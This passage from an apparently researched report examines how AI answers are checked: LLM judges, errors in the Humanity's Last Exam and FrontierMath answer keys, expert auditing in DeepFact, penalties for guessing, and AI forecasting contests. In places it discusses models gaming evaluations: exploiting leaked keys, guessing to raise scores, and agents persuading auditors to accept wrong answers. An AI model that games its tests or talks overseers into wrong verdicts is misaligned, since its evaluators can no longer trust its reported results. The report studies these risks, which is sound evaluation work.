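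Outdated sources need a different check, because they may still be original, honest and carefully written. The reader has to compare the source's date with the date the claim is about, then look for anything newer. For example, a claim can still match a copy of one of the three mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after a day. Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of outdated sources. The FACTS Parametric questions cover only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, and the Search test excludes questions whose answers are likely to change within five years. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model handles recent news well.

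For some claims, no document confirms or contradicts them. For example, nobody publishes a page saying that the program Gaussian has no "isotropic_field" keyword. To confirm that their invented claims were false, Zhu and colleagues required either a reliable source that contradicted the claim or a record that should be complete but lacked the item, rather than just an empty web search. Gaussian's list of keywords would be such a record. There is no complete record of what a mayor thought of a plan in private, so a checker that finds nothing about that should return "unknown".

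An answer may also be spread over several documents, none of which states it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) notes that each claim in ClimateFEVER, a set of statements about climate, needs two to five passages of evidence. A judge that looks for a single supporting passage would reject some true claims of this kind. Claims about a whole field of research can depend on hundreds of papers.

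### Claims about a whole literature

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested LLM judges on claims about perovskites, crystalline materials used in solar cells. They had a database of 45,441 records of experimental cells and wrote 755 questions whose answers a program could compute from it, such as a median efficiency or the number of papers that meet some condition. Six versions of an AI system, each looking up information differently, answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

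Three judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect under three conditions. In the first, they saw the computed value and the permitted margin of error. In the second, they saw up to eight passages the system had retrieved, along with any database queries it had made and their results. In the third, they saw only the question and the answer.

Raw agreement is misleading here, because a judge that rejected everything would be right 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, or κ, which discounts chance agreement:

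κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge, marked 23.0% of answers correct when it saw only the question and the answer. If it had handed out those marks at random, it would have agreed with the computed verdicts on

c = 0.204 × 0.230 + 0.796 × 0.770 ≈ 0.66

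of the answers. It actually agreed on 84.9%, so κ is (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.56. The table gives κ for all three judges:

| Judge | With computed value | With passages | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

Passages barely helped Claude. They more than doubled κ for the two small Qwen models, but κ started so low that both remained poor judges. The passages didn't help more mainly because a judge can't work out the median of several hundred papers from eight passages.

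Claude also did poorly on questions whose answer was in a single paper, accepting 35% of wrong answers without passages and 30% with them. A paper on solar cells reports efficiencies for its best cell and for many others, including cells made only for comparison. A passage may therefore contain the figure in the answer, but for the wrong cell, so missing context can again make a false claim look supported to a judge.

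When given passages, Claude rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones. These errors happened to cancel out, so it marked 20.8% of answers as correct, close to the true 20.4%, and a developer who looked only at the totals might not have noticed them. The small judges' errors were easier to see. When they were given only questions and answers, both ranked the version that looked nothing up as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

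Answers based on database queries were especially hard to judge. Claude accepted 47% of the wrong answers when given no evidence, and 26% when given the queries and results. The queries let it catch some mistakes, such as a program that computed a mean instead of the requested median.

Han and colleagues conclude that judges need reference answers computed from structured data. This is convincing for questions about medians and trends, but the approach depends on somebody having built the database. Claude's κ of 0.982 is less impressive than it looks, because a judge given the computed value and the permitted margin mostly has to compare two numbers.

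Han and colleagues call their ground truth "mathematically absolute", which is too strong. The program's arithmetic is exact, but people decided what to record and how to read the questions. For example, "the highest efficiency" depends on whether it includes tandem cells, which stack two or more light-absorbing layers. A judge without the answer key may have chosen a reasonable reading and been marked wrong. They also found 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies, at least seven of them from papers on cells for indoor light, which aren't comparable with cells tested in standard sunlight. Six of the 755 computed answers depended on these records. Leaving them out hardly changed the results, but in those six cases an AI system could have given the right answer and been marked wrong.

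## Answer keys and how they are corrected

Han and colleagues could compute the answers to their questions about solar cells from a database. For most benchmarks, the answers can't be computed this way, so people write the reference answers, and one person's mistake can cause every model that answers correctly to be marked wrong.

### From a question to a mark

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it. Contributors submitted each question with a short answer and an explanation. The organisers tried the question on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. About 13,000 questions survived, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine these,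 and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. The best 50 questions earned their contributors $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each.

OpenAI's o3-mini compares a model's exam answers with the reference answers and allows for differences of form, such as a decimal instead of a fraction. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has a stricter format. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, which is often a whole number, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

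A contributor can get the answer wrong or leave a condition out of the question, a reviewer can miss the mistake, and the judge can misread a correct answer. HLE's filter also makes wrong reference answers more common. It keeps questions that models appear to fail, and a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models solve 80% of the other questions but match a wrong reference answer only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps 190 of the 950 questions with correct reference answers and about 48 of the 50 with wrong ones. The share of questions with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 20%.

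Careful reviewers could remove wrong answers from an answer key. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Take a test of yes/no questions. Let a be the share of questions that a model really gets right, and e the share of reference answers that are wrong. Suppose also that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the key. With only two options, an answer matches the key if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed score is

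s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time, independently of the key's errors, scores 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16, because a key with error rate e multiplies every gap between such models by 1 − 2e. Someone who knows e can recover a model's true accuracy a from its score s as a = (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

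This correction fails if the model makes the same mistakes as the key. Suppose a second model gives the key's wrong answer on every question in the faulty 10%, and is right on 95% of the other questions. Its true accuracy is 85.5%, but it scores 95.5% and beats the perfect model. This could easily happen, because models learn from many of the same textbooks and websites as the people who write keys. A model that has memorised a leaked key has the same advantage.

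About three-quarters of HLE's questions require an exact answer rather than a choice among options. On these questions, a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong answer in the key, so the second term of the formula is close to zero and the score is roughly a(1 − e). If a quarter of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 75%.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its own agents together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in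 2002, for which the reference answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict it would be a solid rather than a gas.

Scale AI then ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Neither figure is an exact error rate, since a lone dissenter can be mistaken and two experts can miss the same error. Still, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) seems to overstate the key's reliability when it describes every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

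In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam for the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because nobody available had the expertise to settle them.

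It doesn't follow that 1,143 reference answers were wrong. Many revisions may have corrected only the explanation, which graders normally ignore. The score changes give a better estimate:

| Model | Whole exam, before → after | Changed questions only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
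| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

The last column covers only questions whose wording or reference answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on these questions and 10 points on the whole exam, so they must make up about 26% of the text-only questions that Zhai and colleagues used for scoring. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. The seven models in the results stayed in the same order, except that the revision broke one tie.

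Some of the corrections are clear. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that made its own equation impossible to satisfy. With the right masses, three protein molecules and three lipid molecules add up to the stated 101,553 units. Others are open to argument. One question concerns a technique in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts each word with probability

min(1, P(large) / P(small)),

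where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give the word. It asks for the expected acceptance rate if the same model plays both parts. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives. An engineer who has run this check on real hardware could reasonably prefer the original, so the revision may have changed the question that the author meant to ask.

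### FrontierMath's corrections

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and other experts vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. These changes affected 42% of the original problems, including 43% of those in the three easier tiers and 38% of those in Tier 4, the hardest. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

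Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects to write an answer key for, because a calculation can settle who is right. But few people will redo a calculation that takes an expert several days. Strong models made it practical to check every answer.

AI reviewers may also bias the result. An AI reviewer will probably miss an error it makes itself, so this audit, like OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified, tends to find the errors that lower models' scores and miss those that raise them. This selection may account for some of the rise in scores. Human review of every flag prevents false corrections but doesn't catch errors that nobody flagged. To estimate how many of those remain, an auditor would have to check a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree.

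### DeepFact: testing the experts

Auditors usually treat a specialist's judgement as final. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that judgement is on claims from AI-written research reports, where one sentence may draw on several papers.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. From each report, the researchers picked about 40 claims that were important or likely to be wrong, and asked whether the literature supported them, contradicted them or left them open.

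A quarter of the items were hidden claims with known answers. To make a false one, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and planted an error that AI systems had made in a pilot study. For example, they swapped a cause with its effect, attached a citation to the wrong claim or removed a qualification. They checked by hand that the new sentence was wrong. For the true ones, they chose narrow cited claims, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the source supported them. The specialists knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing.

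The specialists got 87 of the 143 hidden claims right, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims were planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors, or 53%. So the result mostly shows how often specialists miss errors designed to look plausible, and their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different. It is still a poor result for people working in their own fields with money at stake.

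Huang and colleagues then introduced a procedure called audit-then-score. An AI agent checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the recorded label, it submits its evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares this with the recorded argument and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. Only then does the agent receive its score. In the study, the specialists were the auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger agent:

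| Round | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 60.8% |
| First audit | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 90.9% |

The procedure also takes less expert time than it might seem. The first round took 65.5% of the total and the three audits together took the other 34.5%, because the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 182.

### Do experts audit better than they label?

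Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the study, offers the explanation that a labeller has to find the evidence as well as judge it, whereas an auditor only compares two cases.

The paper gives percentages for what happened to each hidden claim when an expert audited an agent. They match the first audit and imply these counts:

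| Before the audit | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

On the 63 claims where either the experts or the agent was right, but not both, the experts ended with the correct answer 51 times, or 81%. They would have been correct on 40 if they had always deferred to the agent, so they did judge the arguments. The result was better than either the experts' 87 correct labels or the agent's 104.

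But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of acting as an auditor from the effect of the help the experts received. By the last round, they had seen the claims several times and had read arguments from three agents, the last of which used GPT-5. A labeller with the same search results and extra time might have improved as well. A fairer test would give one group a second look at the evidence without the agent's verdict, and another group the evidence and the verdict. The bottom row of the table also suggests that the auditors added little evidence, since they never recovered a claim that both sides had got wrong. AI agents that audited other agents also improved on the audited agent's accuracy, which suggests that much of the gain comes from combining two checks that tend to miss different errors.

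I would therefore put the finding more narrowly: experts are good at choosing between two arguments when one of them is right.

### The verifier's results

The study also produced a fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report, searches for relevant papers and generates follow-up questions about each one. Running on GPT-4.1, it agreed with the benchmark's labels on 83.4% of 621 claims. A rival research agent scored 69.1%, and older checkers such as SAFE and VeriScore scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. About 59% of the claims were labelled as supported, so the older checkers did no better than a program that accepts every claim.

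DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over its rivals because it had helped to revise the labels as the challenger in the second and third audits. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the habits of the challengers and auditors, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on benchmarks it had not helped to build. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. They raised this estimate to 94.7% after finding that many of the disagreements came from problems with the labels, but they re-examined only the disagreements, so the adjustment could only raise the score.

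### Is a revisable key still external?

Huang and colleagues describe their labels as an "evolving consensus". Most of these labels are not external under the test from the start of this report, because they would change if the auditors found the opposite argument more convincing, even if the papers and claims stayed the same.

The answers for the hidden claims come from how the researchers made the claims, not from a vote. When the researchers swap a cause with its effect in an accurate sentence, the new sentence is wrong whatever the specialists think of it, although the researchers could still have misread the original. The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is therefore measured against something close to an external standard, while the 83.4% mostly measures agreement with audited opinion.

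A revised answer key is still external if the correction rests on something outside the judges. A mathematician who corrects a FrontierMath answer can show the calculation, and anyone can repeat it. In DeepFact, each label comes with an argument that cites sources, so readers can check what those sources contain, but they still have to judge how strongly the sources support a broad claim.

A model that can contest its own marks may also persuade auditors to accept wrong answers. In the first audit, the specialists replaced their correct answer with the agent's wrong one on 4 of the 23 claims where only they had been right. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and training a model to win these appeals might do the same. Hidden claims with known answers offer some protection because they show whether the auditors are accepting bad arguments.

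### Marks for "I don't know"

Even a perfect key can reward guessing if wrong answers carry no penalty. In FrontierMath, a wrong answer and no answer both score 0, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of marking encourages models to make things up. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

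If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, getting 4 of the 40 guesses right. A second model knows the same 60 and declines the rest. Under ordinary marking, the guesser scores 64 and the second model scores 60. With the penalty, the guesser scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 and the second model still scores 60.

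The penalty magnifies the effect of errors in the key. If 10% of the key is wrong and t is 0.9, each answer marked wrong loses 9 points, so a perfect model's expected score per question is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if it declined every question. A benchmark needs very few errors in its key before it can use a high threshold.

The method also works only if the model can predict to some extent when it will be wrong. Mason and Anand found that the stated confidence of four families of open models was higher for invented answers than for correct ones, though many of their questions were designed to elicit invented answers. Models have also looked badly overconfident on HLE, partly because of errors in its answer key. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections.

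### Tests that start without a key

A benchmark can also use questions that nobody has answered, so there is no reference answer to get wrong or leak. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange. Language models screen the proposed answers for mistakes, and experts then check the ones that pass. In the original study, the best model's answers passed screening on 15% of the questions, and the experts confirmed only some of those answers. Screening saves the experts time, but acceptance still depends on their judgement unless the answer can be checked another way.

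Answers in mathematics can often be checked without an answer key. Epoch AI has a FrontierMath set based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. If a problem asks for an example, such as a set of numbers with a certain property, a program may be able to check whether a proposed example has that property. If it asks for a proof, the proof checker Lean can check one, as long as the formal statement matches the problem. Otherwise mathematicians have to read the argument. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret, because some of the problems may be impossible for anyone to solve.

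Somebody also has to know that the problem is still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published.

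## Predictions and hypotheses tested by events and experiments

Nobody has published next year's inflation figure, so a forecaster who gives a probability for it today can't look up the answer the way GPT-5 could look up the solutions to those Erdős problems. The forecaster also can't copy it from a leaked key or remember it from training, and no judge knows it yet. Once somebody has fixed the wording of the question and the source for the answer, the forecast can be scored against the figure that source publishes.

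A single event rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been right about the chance. To judge her, we need many forecasts and a rule for scoring probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

The most common rule comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

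Brier score = (p − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of the event is q. The average score for reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.30 for reporting 100%, and 0.25 for hedging at 50%. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper. Simple accuracy is not proper because it counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. Someone who believes 51% can report 99%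 without worsening her expected score.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope. One in 100 does, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts are useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, which is 20% instead of 10%, so his calibration looks worse. His Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with her 0.0099 (lower is better). His poor calibration is partly due to there being only one conclave, since a group of five can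 then produce only 0% or 20%.

Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of questions. A forecaster with no insight into individual events averages 0.0475 by giving a 5% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, and 0.25 by giving a 50% chance to toss-ups. If a test has equal numbers of both, predicting the rare events perfectly lowers the overall average only to 0.125, while improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on the toss-ups alone lowers it to about 0.10.

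### AI against the best human forecasters

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that by mid-2027 AI systems would overtake its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. By December, the AI systems had nearly caught up.

In spring 2026, ten Pros and the competing bots forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes, the bot team scored

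100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

A score of −20 on such a question means that the bots gave the right answer a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −1 means about 1% lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score, with a p-value of 0.935, which implies roughly the interval in the last row:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
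|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, since either could be ahead by several points. Individual Pros still hold the top four places in the summer ranking, but this may overstate their individual skill, because the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, at least in the spring tournament. The size of the bot team also mattered, since all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

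The other main comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions that nobody can answer when the forecasts are due, and also put 200 of them to people. Half the questions in each round now come from datasets, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

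That comparison is less direct than Metaculus's, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not answered any newer questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, counts 521 dataset questions and only 57 market questions on which their forecasts can be scored. The AI systems answered other questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored −0.017 (95% interval −0.035 to −0.002) and Cassi's system scored −0.022 (−0.040 to −0.006), with intervals that almost coincide.

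Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute plans a new human round. Good Judgment also cites the Metaculus Pros' lead over the bots "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

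AI systems have also started to win open contests. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. The entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and there were hundreds of them, so the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likewise treats such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

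### Leaks, borrowed prices and lucky bets

Because events take time, researchers often test a model on past events. They choose a date, try to withhold everything published after it, and ask about what has happened since. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers leak in several ways. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can infer from a 2025 grading date that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary, and in another the date gave away the answers to at least 10%.

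Search engines leak answers too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages from after 2018, the results still featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even without a search engine, a model may have been trained on information from after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, but gave the correct date when told that its cutoff was that month. The date could have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit that October. Paleka and colleagues don't show that leaks caused any particular system's success, but they give good reason to trust live contests more than tests on past events.

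A model in a live contest can't look up the outcome, but it can still copy other people's forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 36 cents, the price implies about a 36% chance of the event. ForecastBench gives forecasters such prices for its market questions, and Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent this kind of copying.

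Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price supplied with the question was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than submitting the older price would have done. The benchmark's own baseline models, given the price, scored 68.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

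Making money on a market is a better test of independent skill, since copying the price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This was newsworthy because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. A trader who lost the $35 would not have made the news, so a fair test would need the results of everyone who tried.

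After the event, someone has to decide how the question resolved, and that decision can be wrong. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 bot questions, and Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled contracts wrongly or controversially. They also cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an AI search system. Like a mistake in an answer key, a wrong resolution changes what a forecaster should report. If 2% of questions are resolved wrongly, an event that is certain to happen is recorded as a yes only 98% of the time. A forecaster with no doubt about the event would then score best on average by reporting 98%.

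Questions about the same period also depend on one another. Imagine a contest with 100 questions that all turn on an election in which both candidates have an even chance. An honest forecaster reports 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores 0 if he is right and 1 if he is wrong. His average of 0.50 is twice as bad, but he beats the honest forecaster half the time. The Brier score is proper only for someone who cares about the average score, and many contestants care about coming first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had chosen his answers with that aim. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether AI forecasters behave this way. They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't determine all the results. Metaculus gives less weight to some bot questions that are likely to resolve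 together.

Good forecasting questions are scarce, and the quickest to resolve aren't always the most useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes benchmarks for including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved by then mostly had the shortest horizons. While researchers wait for longer-term questions to resolve, they can check a model's forecasts for contradictions, though consistent forecasts may still be wrong. A Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record over several years, so their results in 2026 are weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2035 will be.

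### An AI's hypothesis in the laboratory

Scientists can sometimes cause the event they want to study instead of waiting for it. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis, set up the conditions and observe the result. A control without the supposed cause shows whether the result would have appeared anyway. Replication by another laboratory guards against mistakes in the first one.

An AI system produced a hypothesis of this kind in September 2026. Anthropic had its Claude model search DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect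 bacteria. The string was beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, RNA copied from a string of repeats guides an enzyme to matching DNA, so scientists can choose a new target by changing the RNA. If ART is programmable in the same way, changing the sequences in its repeats should change what the system acts on. Anthropic's scientists ran the experiments themselves and reported that their first results suggested ART could be programmable.

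A control for this prediction could use bacteria that carry the same system with a disabled enzyme. If the effect still appeared, the enzyme could not be its cause. Another control could keep the enzyme but scramble the repeats to test whether their sequence matters. A second laboratory would then have to repeat the experiments, preferably with material it had prepared itself.

Anthropic released its results before peer review and said that the system's function was unknown. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they demonstrated neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Anyone with the database can check the DNA pattern, the claim that ART is programmable has some early support, and gene editing remains a hope. Anthropic's chief executive,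 Dario Amodei, told the United Nations that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", which is accurate only as a statement of possibility.

### Who found it first?

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared. The company replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established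 evidence that Anthropic used his work.

Anthropic's statement about published work and Mestre's claim about unpublished work can both be true. No experiment on ART could show whether Mestre or Claude discovered it, because the enzyme would behave the same way whoever noticed it first. If another laboratory confirmed all of Anthropic's results, that would show that the system works as described. Someone would have to compare dated drafts, analyses and conversations to settle who came first, and would have to inspect Anthropic's training data to find out whether Mestre's work reached the model. Outsiders can't inspect that data at present.

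Whose idea ART was matters more for judging Claude than for biology, since it doesn't affect whether ART is useful to patients. But anyone who takes the discovery as evidence of what AI agents can do alone needs to know that the idea wasn't already in the training data. The same is true when a model is tested on forecasting past events.

Mestre's earlier finding does not appear to be a replication. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his account that his group found the RNA molecules by analysing the same data that Anthropic says its AI retrieved, which came from a 2022 experiment. The agreement between the two analyses makes a misreading of the data less likely, but a fault in the original experiment would affect both. Amodei also mentioned a comparable system that a Stanford team had described independently, but that system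 is distinct from ART, so it can't replicate the result either.

### When acting on a prediction hides the outcome

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing within a year, so the city repairs it and it stands. Scored as an ordinary forecast, her warning gets a terrible Brier score of 0.81, even though it may have saved lives. She could instead have forecast what would happen without repairs, but that forecast couldn't be scored once the city repaired the bridge.

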